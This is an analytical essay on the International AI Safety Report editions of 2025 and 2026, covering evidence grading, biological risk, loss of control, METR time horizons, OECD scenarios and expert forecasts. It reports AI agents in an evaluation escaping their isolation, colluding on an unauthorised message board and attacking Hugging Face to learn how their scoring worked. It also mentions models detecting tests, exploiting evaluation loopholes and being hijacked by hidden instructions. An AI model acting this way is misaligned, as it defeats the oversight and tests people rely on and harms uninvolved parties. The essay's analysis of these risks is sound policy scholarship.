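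The chapter comes closest to counting experts when it cites a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Several hundred AI researchers and developers signed it, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. A government can learn little about the probability of extinction from the number of signatories, because someone who puts the risk at 1% could reasonably sign, and so could someone who puts it at 50%.

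### Biological weapons

The chapter on biological and chemical attacks reports what tests had found and explains why published research could not show how much the findings mattered. It does not describe opposing sides.

The results had changed during 2024. In earlier tests, several models had given no significant advantage over the internet in planning a biological weapon. OpenAI reported that evaluators preferred o1's plans to those of experts with a PhD 72% of the time. It concluded that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats, and raised its rating of the risk from "low" to "medium".

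The International AI Safety Report qualifies its claim that language models can write better plans than experts. OpenAI had not tested whether o1 helped novices, and nobody had published a test of novices doing laboratory work under a model's instructions. The model also left out crucial safety details, and a good plan does not supply the materials or manual skill needed to carry it out. The executive summary says an AI system "sometimes" outperformed experts, but one paragraph in the chapter opens by stating, without qualification, that language models could improve on plans by people with a relevant PhD.

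The executive summary attributes the uncertainty about biological weapons to much of the relevant research being classified. The chapter adds that information about malicious actors and the technical obstacles they face is confidential, and that testing is often illegal because it is dangerous. Some of the answers may already have existed in government files, but the report drew on published research and could not use them. The evidence on the pace of AI progress, by contrast, was public and supported several views.

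This is awkward for an evidence base that governments are supposed to share. States with large intelligence services may know more than the report contains, and other states cannot check what they claim to know. The nominees on the Advisory Panel could comment on the draft, but those with access to secret material could hardly include it in comments that the Secretariat would circulate.

The chapter also lacks the figures needed to turn test results into a risk estimate, such as how many groups would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed without AI. Suppose ten groups tried in a decade, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of success. The chance of at least one success would be about 1%, and a model that doubled each group's chance would raise it to about 2%. If 100 groups tried, the same model would raise it from about 10% to about 18%. The 72% figure measures neither the number of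 groups nor how much a better plan improves a group's chances.

Even the test results are hard to compare. The report notes that some evaluators use "novice" for any member of the public and others for people with a bachelor's degree in a particular field, while an "expert" might have a PhD or decades of experience. Some tests define neither term. Agreeing on these definitions would be an easy first step towards a common method, since no state would have to reveal a secret.

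### How the writers graded the evidence

AI researchers often publish their results before other scientists have reviewed them, so a report limited to peer-reviewed work would have been badly out of date. The writers took over a rule from the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which allowed sources without peer review as long as they were of high quality. In the January 2025 edition they list six signs of quality:

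- The work makes an original contribution.
- It engages thoroughly with earlier research.
- It discusses objections in good faith.
- It describes its methods clearly and examines the choice of them.
- It makes its limitations clear.
- It has influenced other scientists.

These criteria are sensible for deciding what to read but less useful for deciding what to believe, because the report does not explain how many signs of quality a source needs or mark which sources have them. Influence is also a doubtful sign of quality, since a famous company's announcement may be influential even if it is wrong. Readers have to turn to the list at the back to tell whether a numbered reference is a replicated experiment or a single preprint.

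The report marks references only with an asterisk, which identifies company reports and preprints by who produced them and does not rate their quality. The writers assigned the asterisks using the affiliations printed on each publication and warn that the marking is not exhaustive.

The asterisk rule does not cover company research that appeared in a journal or at a conference. Two 2022 papers describe training language models with human feedback. Ouyang et al., mostly from OpenAI, appeared at a conference and has no asterisk, while Bai et al., mostly from Anthropic, is a preprint and has one. The paper on AlphaFold 3, a biological model from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, has no asterisk either, because *Nature* published it. Peer review is a good reason to trust a paper more, but it doesn't remove its authors' commercial interest. Readers who treat every unmarked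 source as independent will be wrong fairly often.

A reader who follows the asterisk through the three chapters still finds that the 94.8% on MATH, the scheming result and the 72% for biological plans all come from OpenAI's own publications about o1. There was little alternative, since OpenAI had tested the model before anyone else could. The chapter on loss of control warns that economic incentives may bias the evidence companies collect about their own systems, and it calls evidence from independent evaluators especially valuable.

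Most of the chapters on risks also identify evidence gaps, which is one of the edition's best features. For scams and fake images, the report notes that reliable statistics are missing, partly because banks hesitate to disclose fraud and victims may be embarrassed. For loss of control, it calls for studies of misalignment (AI behaviour that conflicts with what people intend) in existing systems, more realistic mathematical models, and analysis of which capabilities would be dangerous. These lists would help a research funder, and would help more if the report had ranked the gaps or explained which result would move an expert from the "implausible" camp to the "likely" one.

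The January 2025 report uses words such as "likely", "unlikely" and "cannot be ruled out" throughout its three chapters without giving them fixed meanings, whereas the IPCC ties such words to stated probability ranges. The February 2026 edition distinguishes risks with robust empirical evidence, such as harms from AI-generated media, from risks for which the evidence comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. This distinction is helpful, but it grades the evidence for a risk and not its probability.

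The January 2025 glossary defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm, but none of the three passages gives a probability. The executive summary acknowledges that AI lacks the quantitative risk estimates available in other safety-critical fields.

### Whether naming the camps is enough

A government can quote this edition accurately in support of almost any policy. One that wants to leave developers alone can cite the experts who expected slow progress and considered loss of control implausible, and add that making weapons still requires rare skills, while one that wants strict rules can cite the experts who expected extremely rapid progress and thought loss of control likely. Nothing in the edition suggests that the experts on either side are few or that their views are poorly supported.

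Princeton University's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* notes that US Vice President J.D. Vance signalled a move in American policy from AI safety to AI opportunity at the Paris summit, a few weeks after the report was published. He could have done so without disputing any of the report's findings, because it left open how large the risks are and did not cover AI's benefits.

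The wording also doesn't show how many people held each view. The edition had 62 writers and senior advisers. The sentence about the three camps would have been accurate whether 60 of them thought loss of control implausible or 60 thought it likely, as long as one person held each of the other two views.

There were good reasons to describe the disagreement without giving a verdict. Research on these questions was unsettled, and a single verdict would have made it look settled. A majority of experts can be wrong, and Bengio chose these experts himself, so a count of their opinions would partly have reflected his selection. If he had weighed the camps himself, states that thought him alarmist would have dismissed the result. Even without a verdict, a minister who faces the evidence dilemma benefits from knowing that serious people disagree about a severe outcome.

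This defence works against the demand for a verdict, but much less well against a request for the spread of opinion. The report could have included every contributor's anonymous probability for one defined event over one period. A range from 0.1% to 40%, for example, would not make anything look settled. Newspapers would probably have reported the average as a forecast, even though the contributors were not a representative sample of the field. I don't think these drawbacks are worse than the problem with a sentence that fits 60 sceptics and 60 alarmed experts equally well.

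The contributors held a range of views, with Hinton and Russell on one side and Narayanan on the other. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton and dismisses the fear of an AI catastrophe, did not take part. The report does not attach contributors' names to positions, so readers cannot learn from it what Narayanan or Russell thought of the finished chapter on loss of control. According to its disclaimer, it does not represent the views of the Chair or of any particular writer or adviser. Only the Advisory Panel had the right to add a note of dissent.

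### The choice of risks

A week after publication, Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, criticised the report in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) for not discussing how complete its list of risks was or how the writers had decided what to include. The camps differ over how likely a listed risk is, so someone who thinks the list omits the most important risk does not belong to any of them.

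Dobbe blames the omission on a technical view of safety. He works in system safety, a field that has dealt with software hazards for decades by looking at machines, operators, managers and rules together. He argues that testing an AI model alone cannot establish that it is safe, because its safety depends on who uses it and for what. He was therefore not surprised that the report found AI tests unreliable and numerical risk estimates lacking. He welcomed a passage in the report that recommends system safety, but complained that the executive summary leaves it out.

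Dobbe's point about the list of risks is fair. The report explains why it excludes military AI and systems built for a single task, but those reasons don't explain how it chose among the risks of general-purpose AI. His charge that the report's outlook is purely technical is only partly fair. Its section on managing risk is about technical approaches, but the report also discusses competition between companies and how little those companies tell governments, as Dobbe acknowledges. He wrote quickly, to influence the Paris summit, and describes his response as far from comprehensive.

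If Dobbe is right, a common method could not assign one level of risk to a model. States would have to agree first on a list of hazards and then estimate the risk in each setting where people use the model, such as a hospital or a benefits office. This approach would suit harms that are already happening, because investigators can visit those places. It would be much harder to apply to biological weapons, because the attacker chooses the setting and keeps it secret.

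## How fast the findings age, and the updates between editions

Writing on the January 2025 edition ended on 5 December 2024, and the edition was published 55 days later. In between, OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, the model behind much of the edition's newest evidence. The chapters on capabilities and risks were therefore one model out of date when they were published.

### The Chair's note on o3

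Bengio added a two-page "Chair's note" ahead of the key findings rather than reopen the chapters, which would have meant another round of comments shortly before the Paris summit.

In the note, Bengio reported that o3 had done much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science, outperforming many, though not all, human experts on some of them. It had made a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that many experts, "including myself", had until recently thought out of reach. He attributed the gains partly to inference scaling, which means giving a model more computing power while it works on a problem. This makes each answer more expensive, but he pointed to R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released that January, as evidence that researchers were already bringing the cost down.

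Bengio was more cautious about the risks. OpenAI had shared early test results, but nobody had published anything on o3's performance in open-ended work outside tests. He wrote that there was no information to confirm or rule out major new risks, and that o3's abilities might help defenders as well as attackers. He left the edition's risk assessments unchanged but asked people to read them knowing that AI had become more capable since the edition was written.

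The note gives only the Chair's own judgement. He wrote it in the first person and attributed none of it to the writing group or the Advisory Panel. He was entitled to add it because he had final say over content, but the edition's disclaimer about not representing his views can hardly apply to these two pages.

Readers still had to work out what the note changed. According to the chapter on loss of control, the necessary capabilities were unlikely within several years unless progress was extremely rapid, and Bengio was now suggesting that progress might accelerate. The first imaginary ministry in the previous section put the chance of extremely rapid progress at 10%, which led to an estimate of 1.9% for loss of control. If the o3 results persuaded its officials to double that 10% and change nothing else, the capabilities estimate would become 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.05, or 14%, and the estimate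 for loss of control would become 2.8%. The ministry could make that correction in an afternoon and show other governments which input it had changed, whereas Bengio had no inputs to change and could only attach a warning.

### The October update on capabilities

The first Key Update came out nine months later. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) gives the pace of the field as one reason for it. Another is that people get used to each advance so quickly that they lose track of how fast AI is improving. Models that reason step by step were new in January 2025, and by October millions of people used them every day without remarking on them. In a press release from the International AI Safety Report (2025), Bengio called the update a "bridge" to the edition planned for early 2026.

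Its main finding was that most of the year's gains had come from new training techniques and inference scaling rather than from larger training runs. Bengio's note had pointed in this direction and has held up well on this. The finding matters for regulation because a rule that singles out models by the computation used to train them will miss improvements that come afterwards.

In 2025, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to about 25%. The best score on FrontierMath, whose problems take mathematicians hours or days, rose from about 10% to about 25%. The FrontierMath figure was out of date within a year. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the benchmark's hardest tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

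The evidence from workplaces was much less impressive. The best AI agents completed fewer than 40% of tasks in a realistic simulation of customer service, and 30% in a simulated software firm. Experiments at large companies found that developers with AI tools finished 26% more tasks, but a study of 16 experienced developers found that tasks took 19% longer with AI. These findings will probably age more slowly than the test scores, because companies change their habits more slowly than AI developers release models.

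The update also gives a stated probability, which is rare in the series. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had judged it 95–100% likely that AI would make cyberattacks more effective by 2027. The forecast uses calibrated language, but the event it describes is so broad that it could hardly fail to happen. A government deciding how much to spend on defending hospitals would need to know how many more attacks would succeed.

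### The November update on safeguards

The second Key Update followed six weeks after the first and covered safeguards and risk management. Its best-known finding is that at least 12 companies had a Frontier AI Safety Framework, more than twice as many as at the start of 2025. In these documents, companies describe how they plan to test their most capable models and what they will do if one proves dangerous, such as restricting access or pausing development. The 12 include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

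The number alone makes the situation look better than it was. Many of the measures are voluntary, and a cited study found that companies had kept earlier voluntary promises inconsistently. They did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on protecting their models from theft. Technical safeguards were also unreliable. Attackers given ten attempts to hide malicious instructions in the material a model reads succeeded about half the time.

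A less publicised finding of the second Key Update matters more for the prospect of joint risk estimates. The update concluded that companies lacked clear methods for defining acceptable levels of risk and for linking a model's capabilities to those levels. Many frameworks set a capability threshold without explaining how much harm to expect once a model crosses it. The update also attributed part of the uncertainty about safeguards to a shortage of shared metrics. So in November 2025 even the companies with the best access to the models had no common method that governments could have borrowed.

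### Who checked the updates

The October update has about 20 pages of text and the November update has 17, each followed by a long list of references. The 2026 edition has 220 pages, according to Transformer.

Thirteen writers drafted the November update under Bengio, with 23 senior advisers, and the Advisory Panel gave technical feedback. The acknowledgements list three other people who commented, but no companies or civil society organisations as reviewers. The October update seems to have had somewhat more outside input, since the Australian Department of Industry's *First key update* (2025) names four Australian organisations from civil society and industry among the contributors. Bengio and colleagues list about 70 individual specialists as informal reviewers of the 2026 edition, in addition to companies and civil society organisations. One of these specialists, Roel Dobbe, had criticised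 the first edition's choice of risks a year earlier.

The updates have fewer readers to catch mistakes. For example, the November update cites reference 150 for its sentence on China's AI Safety Governance Framework, but reference 150 is a Californian law. The mistake does not affect the finding, but it is awkward in a publication meant to let governments check the evidence.

### Half-hour tasks

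The February 2026 edition covers evidence from before December 2025. Among its headline findings, Bengio and colleagues state that AI agents can "reliably" complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from less than 10 minutes a year earlier. The press release issued the same day describes agents completing some software tasks that would take a programmer "multiple hours" (International AI Safety Report, 2026).

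The edition's half-hour figure and the press release's figure can both be true, because the length of task an agent can complete depends on how often it has to succeed. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, gives models tasks that it has timed skilled people doing. It then estimates the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon, which METR also estimates, is much shorter. The edition's half-hour is presumably based on a high success rate like this, and the press release's figure on a lower one. Neither the headline finding nor the press release gives the success rate, so a minister who saw only those two sentences would think one was wrong.

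METR's figures for the 50% horizon rose quickly over the period:

| Model | Date | Length of task completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

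The first three figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and a correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its tasks are too short to test models that capable. The figure in the last row is therefore a lower bound, and METR's chart cannot show how far later models exceed it.

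These figures aren't directly comparable to the half-hour, because they use a lower standard of success. The UK AI Security Institute, which houses most of the Report's Secretariat, provides a closer comparison. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimated that METR's 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. If the half-hour was right at the end of November 2025 and this rate continued, the horizon would have reached about two and a half hours by early October 2026, though no measurement confirms this extrapolation.

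The later evidence does not undermine the finding as a description of late 2025, but it makes the finding badly out of date as a description of "now", the word the edition uses. The later evidence also does not show that agents can do a programmer's job. METR's tasks are mostly well-defined software work with a clear test of success, and the agent completes a 12-hour task only half the time.

Findings also age when the method of measurement changes. In their October 2025 article, Bengio and colleagues put the longest time horizon in August 2025 at just over two hours. The best model that month was probably GPT-5, which METR's January 2026 table puts at more than three and a half hours. If so, the figure for the same model rose because the measurement changed. Two governments that each quoted a different figure without naming the version of the test would seem to disagree about the model.

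### Loss of control and the Hugging Face attack

The 2026 edition also concludes that current AI systems lack the capabilities needed for loss of control. Bengio sounded less comfortable in his interview with Transformer at the launch, saying that several concerns had been only theoretical until that year and that researchers were starting to see evidence for them. The magazine lists early signs of deception, cheating and awareness of being tested.

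Five months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI concluded that a swarm of its agents had probably carried it out, and began containing them.

The agents had been taking part in an evaluation of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

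Whether this contradicts the edition depends on both parts of the definition of loss of control. OpenAI's systems were arguably outside anyone's control for a few days. The agents were acting without OpenAI's authorisation against a company that had not agreed to take part, and OpenAI did not discover who was behind the attack until nine days after it began. But OpenAI had a clear path to regaining control, because it could trace the attack to its agents and act against them.

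The edition's sentence therefore still holds if read strictly. It also described the systems of late 2025, so an attack by newer agents in July 2026 cannot show that it was wrong when it was written. But the attack does refute the more comfortable reading, that a system without the capabilities for loss of control can be tested safely behind a barrier. These agents got past their isolation, cooperated in large numbers and broke into a real company, apparently just to raise their test scores and without any aim of escaping or gaining power.

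The attack is relevant to loss of control because the agents were supposed to hack only inside an evaluation, and the worry is that a system will pursue its task beyond the limits people set. It is arguably weak evidence about AI in ordinary use, because OpenAI had asked the agents to hack things, and a chatbot that drafts letters has no such instructions.

The same edition's warning about evaluations has aged much better. It had become more common, the report found, for models to tell tests apart from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. The October 2025 update had still described the evidence for such behaviour as coming mainly from laboratory experiments, with significant uncertainty about real-world situations, but since July 2026 there has been a real-world case with a victim.

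Government officials and outside scientists cannot easily turn this case into a new risk estimate. They would need to know which capabilities the 2026 judgement referred to, how much of each a system would need, and which of them the agents displayed. A short judgement on "current systems" does not include these details, so two experts can read METR's findings and disagree about whether the judgement still holds.

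### After February 2026

No Key Update appears to have come out since the 2026 edition, and no third edition seems to have been publicly announced by early October 2026. The firmest dated evidence on the updates is indirect. When the Australian Department of Industry revised its page on the October 2025 update on 1 June 2026, it still described that update as the first of two.

The series may be continuing despite the silence. Planning for the 2026 edition ran from February to July 2025, and the same team produced the October and November updates while drafting it. If a third edition is to appear in early 2027, its writers should already be at work, possibly without a public announcement. But on the 2025 schedule, an update on capabilities would be due this month, and the Hugging Face attack would be an obvious subject. Nearly three months after the attack, governments that rely on the Report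 for a shared account of it still don't have one.

### Speed against breadth

The IPCC can take five to seven years over an assessment because the climate usually does not change much between the last draft and publication. A rough calculation shows how quickly findings about AI agents could go out of date. Suppose the length of task that agents can complete doubles every four months, and an annual report stops taking new evidence two months before publication. The report's figure for task length is then too low by a factor of about 1.4 on the day it appears. When the next edition replaces it a year later, the evidence is 14 months old and the figure is too low by a factor of about 11.

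Key Updates help keep the findings current, mainly by filling the gap between editions. They do less to shorten the delay between the evidence cutoff and publication. The November update cites preprints from October, so its newest evidence was still several weeks old when it came out, not much less than the eight weeks for the January 2025 edition.

Other forms of publication are faster and have fewer people behind them. Bengio needed only his own judgement for the note on o3. METR had no government nominees to consult and published its investigation about six weeks after the Hugging Face attack. A sceptical government can dismiss the note as one man's opinion and the investigation as one organisation's research, but it is harder to dismiss an edition that its own nominee has read in draft. Broad participation did not keep the half-hour figure up to date, however. The figure would have been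 too low by spring even if 30 charities and 18 companies had confirmed that it was accurate.

The report's figures would stay useful for longer if each came with the date of the evidence, the success rate and the recent rate of change. An official could use "half an hour at 80% success in November 2025, doubling about every four months" to estimate the figure for any later month, and METR or anyone else could show if the estimate was wrong. The 2026 edition goes some way towards this by including forecasts. The approach works for quantities that researchers measure repeatedly, such as task lengths, but not for the judgement on loss of control, which nobody measures on a scale.

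Governments have good reason to argue over what counts as a success, which tasks belong in the test and who may see the results, since these choices affect every later figure, but much less reason to comment on each new measurement. The Advisory Panel could therefore review the method once a year and let a small team publish new figures every month.

But the method ages too. METR introduced a new version of its test in January 2026, corrected its calculations in March, and by May was warning that its tasks had become too short for the best models. It could do all this without outside approval. A panel of more than 30 nominees, whose rules require only two meetings per report, would probably still have been discussing the first change when the third was needed.

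## Scope, scenarios and forecasts in the February 2026 report

In his foreword to the February 2026 edition, Bengio says that it covers fewer kinds of risk than the previous one. He also says that it now uses scenarios from the OECD and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about future events and compares their answers with those of skilled forecasters. The narrower scope made the Report more useful to some governments than to others. The scenarios and forecasts brought it closer to providing numbers that governments could compare, but those numbers are about what AI will be able to do.

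### Fewer risks

Bengio and colleagues define "emerging risks" as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2026 edition covers eight: criminal uses of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, effects on jobs, and threats to human autonomy, such as people accepting an AI system's answers without checking them. A footnote lists bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as subjects covered in the January 2025 edition but not in this one. The 2026 edition also has no equivalent of the 2025 sections on the gap between countries in AI research and the dominance of a few companies.

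Bengio argues that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower Report complements other efforts, including the UN Panel. The Bletchley Declaration gives the narrower scope some support, since it singled out misuse, loss of control and cybersecurity as risks at the frontier of AI and treated fairness, privacy and human rights as broader concerns.

Dobbe had complained that the first edition did not explain how the writers chose their risks. The second at least states a rule, but the rule doesn't fit the list of risks very well. The edition covers fake intimate images, although criminals do not need the newest models to make them. The environmental effects of AI do grow as the frontier advances, because developers advance it by building enormous data centres. Yet Bengio and colleagues cite more than $100 billion of planned data centres as a sign that capabilities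 will keep improving, and treat electricity mainly as a possible limit on progress. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), the OECD paper behind the scenarios, also mentions people who live near data centres, and describes a project in Chile that was temporarily halted over concerns about its water use.

Governments that host leading developers or run AI testing institutes probably gain most, since they can act directly on frontier risks by testing a model before release. Smaller states gain too, because a biological attack or a wave of cyberattacks could reach any of them and few could review the evidence alone. The writers also have more time to examine each remaining risk properly.

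The report's scope disadvantages governments whose citizens mostly use AI built elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues estimate that adoption is still below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. An official there may care most about whether a system works in the local language and treats people fairly. The report cites a study in which AI models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday American culture but only 12% of questions about Ethiopian culture. It presents this result in the capabilities chapter as a limitation of current systems, and no section examines what happens when a hospital or benefits office relies on a system with this limitation.

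Ashwini Vaishnaw, a minister in India, which hosted the 2026 summit, titled his foreword "Enabling equitable access to AI for all". He links AI safety in India and the Global South with inclusion and institutional readiness, and describes fair access to computing power and data as essential. The edition mostly does not assess these priorities, and none of its eight risk sections is about unequal access. Vaishnaw also lists concentration of power among the subjects the edition reviews, although no section has that title. He praises the edition's practical advice on testing models and setting danger thresholds.

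The narrowing makes sense as a division of labour if the UN Panel covers the subjects that the Report dropped, but the Panel did not release its preliminary report until July 2026, five months after the Report dropped them. The narrower scope is a bigger problem for a common method, because a government that worries about bias or water use has less reason to help estimate the risk of loss of control if nobody will estimate the risks it cares about. Bengio may have hoped that sceptical governments would find a shorter list easier to support, but the shorter list did not keep the support of the United States.

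### The OECD's four scenarios

The January 2025 edition described progress as anything from "slow to extremely rapid" without defining either term. The 2026 edition replaces this range with four scenarios for 2030. Hobbs and colleagues built them from published research, interviews with nine experts and past trends, using information available up to October 2025.

The report's scenarios use two measures to describe how capable AI would be. METR's measure is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. The OECD's indicators score AI from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, including language, creativity and physical manipulation, with 5 roughly equal to human ability. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on each ability.

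In "Progress Stalls", the most capable systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. They finish in minutes some tasks that take people hours, but they still invent facts and need detailed instructions. The scenario assumes that either larger models and more training in reasoning stop producing worthwhile gains or investment collapses, and that no major new technique makes up for it. The OECD compares this to passenger aircraft, whose speed rose until about 1960 and then levelled off at roughly 500 knots. Hobbs and colleagues also give reasons to doubt their scenario. Some useful inventions are likely within five years, and larger models would bring some improvement even if the gains were disappointing.

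In the "Progress Slows" scenario, the current approach to building AI matures and the easiest discoveries have already been made, as happened with antibiotics after the 1960s. Investors see lower returns, and shortages of data or energy hold back progress. AI systems become useful assistants that can handle clearly defined tasks lasting hours or days, but they struggle to learn new skills once in use, and robots work mostly in factories and laboratories.

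Under "Progress Continues", developers keep enlarging their models without hitting serious limits before 2030, and find at least partial solutions to weaknesses such as poor memory. The report compares this progress to Moore's law, the doubling of computing power on chips about every two years over five decades. In this scenario, AI systems can carry out many entirely digital professional tasks that would take a person a month, with people setting the direction and the systems doing most of the remaining work.

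The "Progress Accelerates" scenario assumes continued progress, major breakthroughs and a growing contribution from AI to its own development. In this scenario, AI systems match or surpass people at cognitive work and can revise broad strategic goals when circumstances change, but they still lag behind people in most physical jobs. The OECD compares the scenario to DNA sequencing, which became cheaper at an accelerating rate after 2000 as new methods appeared.

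| Scenario | Assumed growth in task length | Software task completed half the time, mid-2030 | Scores on the nine abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | One more doubling, then a plateau | 4 hours | 2 to 3 |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days | 2 to 4 |
| Progress Continues | Doubling at the current rate, about every seven months | 24 days | 3 to 4 |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling is 10% faster | More than a month | 4 to 5 |

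A "day" in these figures seems to mean 24 hours of work. Agents managed tasks of about two and a quarter hours in 2025, and eight doublings of that make 576 hours, which is 24 days of 24 hours or 72 eight-hour working days. An official who assumed working days would underestimate the scenario by a factor of three. The first scenario's four-hour figure also went out of date immediately. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month as the report, could manage tasks of about 12 hours, which is well above four even allowing for METR's change of test. AI could still stall, but at a higher level than the OECD described.

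The OECD attaches no probabilities to the scenarios because, Hobbs and colleagues explain, the future is too uncertain and the evidence is not strong enough to rule out any of the four. The performance that the interviewed experts expected in 2030 fitted "Progress Slows" and "Progress Continues", although all of them thought a wide range of outcomes plausible. Bengio and colleagues omit this and write that there is little expert consensus on which path is most likely. They also omit the OECD paper's eight variants, which range from a "forgetful AI" that reasons well but cannot retain what it learns to superintelligence.

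A precaution that costs 1 billion euros and would save 10 billion only if progress accelerates is worth buying if the chance of acceleration is above 10%. A finance ministry could use the scenarios to work out what it would need in each future, but not to decide how much to spend on preparing for each, because that depends on how likely each one is.

Even without odds, the scenarios improve on the 2025 wording because people in 2030 will be able to check which one came closest. They also make disagreements between governments easier to spot. The OECD treats a plateau as plausible, but the UK government, which hosts the Report's Secretariat, appears to rule one out. Its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) lists as a key finding that AI capabilities will continue to increase.

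### The forecasting panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the survey that supplied most of the forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. It also surveyed the public and a group of "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting political events. In the first three rounds, which began in June 2025, the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and explained their reasoning in writing.

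For most questions, each expert gave a low, a middle and a high forecast, and thought the real figure was equally likely to fall above or below the middle one. The Institute reported the median of the middle forecasts. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of working hours in the United States by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10%. The experts were much more cautious than the heads of leading AI companies, who were predicting human-level AI or better between 2026 and 2029.

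Experts' forecasts varied widely around the medians. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, but a quarter of the experts put the chance above 81% and another quarter put it below 30%. Across all the questions that allowed experts to express uncertainty, 51% of the variation in forecasts came from differences between experts and 49% from each expert's own uncertainty.

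The 2025 edition could have used this kind of information for its three camps. It shows how far apart the experts are, and that about half the uncertainty would remain even if they all adopted the same middle forecast.

Bengio and colleagues use little of this material. They report that experts saw a 50% chance of AI reaching 55% on the FrontierMath benchmark by 2027, and 75% by 2030. They call the problems "undergraduate-level", whereas Murphy and colleagues compare them to problems that a doctoral student might spend several days on. The report also omits the range of forecasts, in which 23% of the experts expected a score of at least 90% by 2030. Those experts seem to have been closer to the truth, given GPT-6 Astra's later result on the benchmark's hardest tier.

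The report also replaces one numerical forecast with a word. It says experts expect the use of self-driving vehicles to be "limited" in 2030, citing the same survey, in which the median expert expected autonomous vehicles to provide 20% of ride-hailing trips in the United States. Ministers would disagree about whether that is limited.

The panel also came close to giving the probabilities that the OECD declined to give. It considered three scenarios of its own, and the average expert gave 28% to slow progress, in which AI stays close to its current level, and 23% to rapid progress. That leaves 49% for the moderate scenario. But the Institute had asked the experts to predict how the panel itself would judge progress in 2030. Panellists who have lived through the same events may still disagree about which scenario fits best, so these percentages are not quite the probabilities of the scenarios.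 Readers objected to how the Institute had presented the result, and according to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute revised its report.

In a small pilot study, METR asked forecasters about something closer to danger, the chance that AI progress would speed up so much that six years of advances, such as those between 2018 and 2024, would take only two. Bengio and colleagues report a median of 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. The figure rose to 18% if AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects, presumably for the superforecasters, since the experts' figure was already higher. If such a speed-up counts as the OECD's accelerating scenario, the finance ministry should pay for its precaution if it uses the experts' figure, but not if it uses the superforecasters'.

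The edition's extrapolation of task length is easier to check. Agents could complete half-hour tasks 80% of the time, and doubling that length every seven months gives eight hours in about March 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a later round of the institute's survey, in which the median superforecaster also expected eight hours at 80% success by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2037. These forecasts are all of the same measurement, so it should be clear within a few years which was closest.

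### How the wording on two risks changed

The 2025 executive summary reported that an AI system "sometimes" outperformed experts with a PhD at planning how to make a biological weapon. In the 2026 summary, Bengio and colleagues write that several developers added safeguards because they "could not exclude the possibility" that their models would help novices.

The 2026 sentence is more worrying in one respect, because it concerns help for novices, whereas the 2025 tests compared AI with experts. Novices far outnumber experts, so helping them could greatly increase the number of possible attackers. But the 2026 sentence describes something companies failed to rule out, not something a model had done, as in 2025. Whether a company can rule it out depends on how much proof it demands as well as on the model. A company that thought the chance of meaningful help was 1% could truthfully write the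 same sentence as one that thought it was 40%.

The explanation of the uncertainty also changed. The 2025 summary attributed it to classified research, while the 2026 summary attributes it to the difficulty of knowing how far "material barriers" still hold attackers back. The 2025 chapter had mentioned these barriers, but as a reason for caution about its test results.

The 2025 summary reported broad agreement among experts that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control. The 2026 summary states as fact that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks" and adds that they are "improving in relevant areas".

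The summary no longer mentions the three camps of 2025 on loss of control. It instead describes what current systems lack and the direction of change, but not how likely loss of control is. This is partly progress, because outsiders can check a claim about what current systems lack. But a minister who reads only the summary no longer learns that some experts consider loss of control likely within years.

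### How much the experts agree

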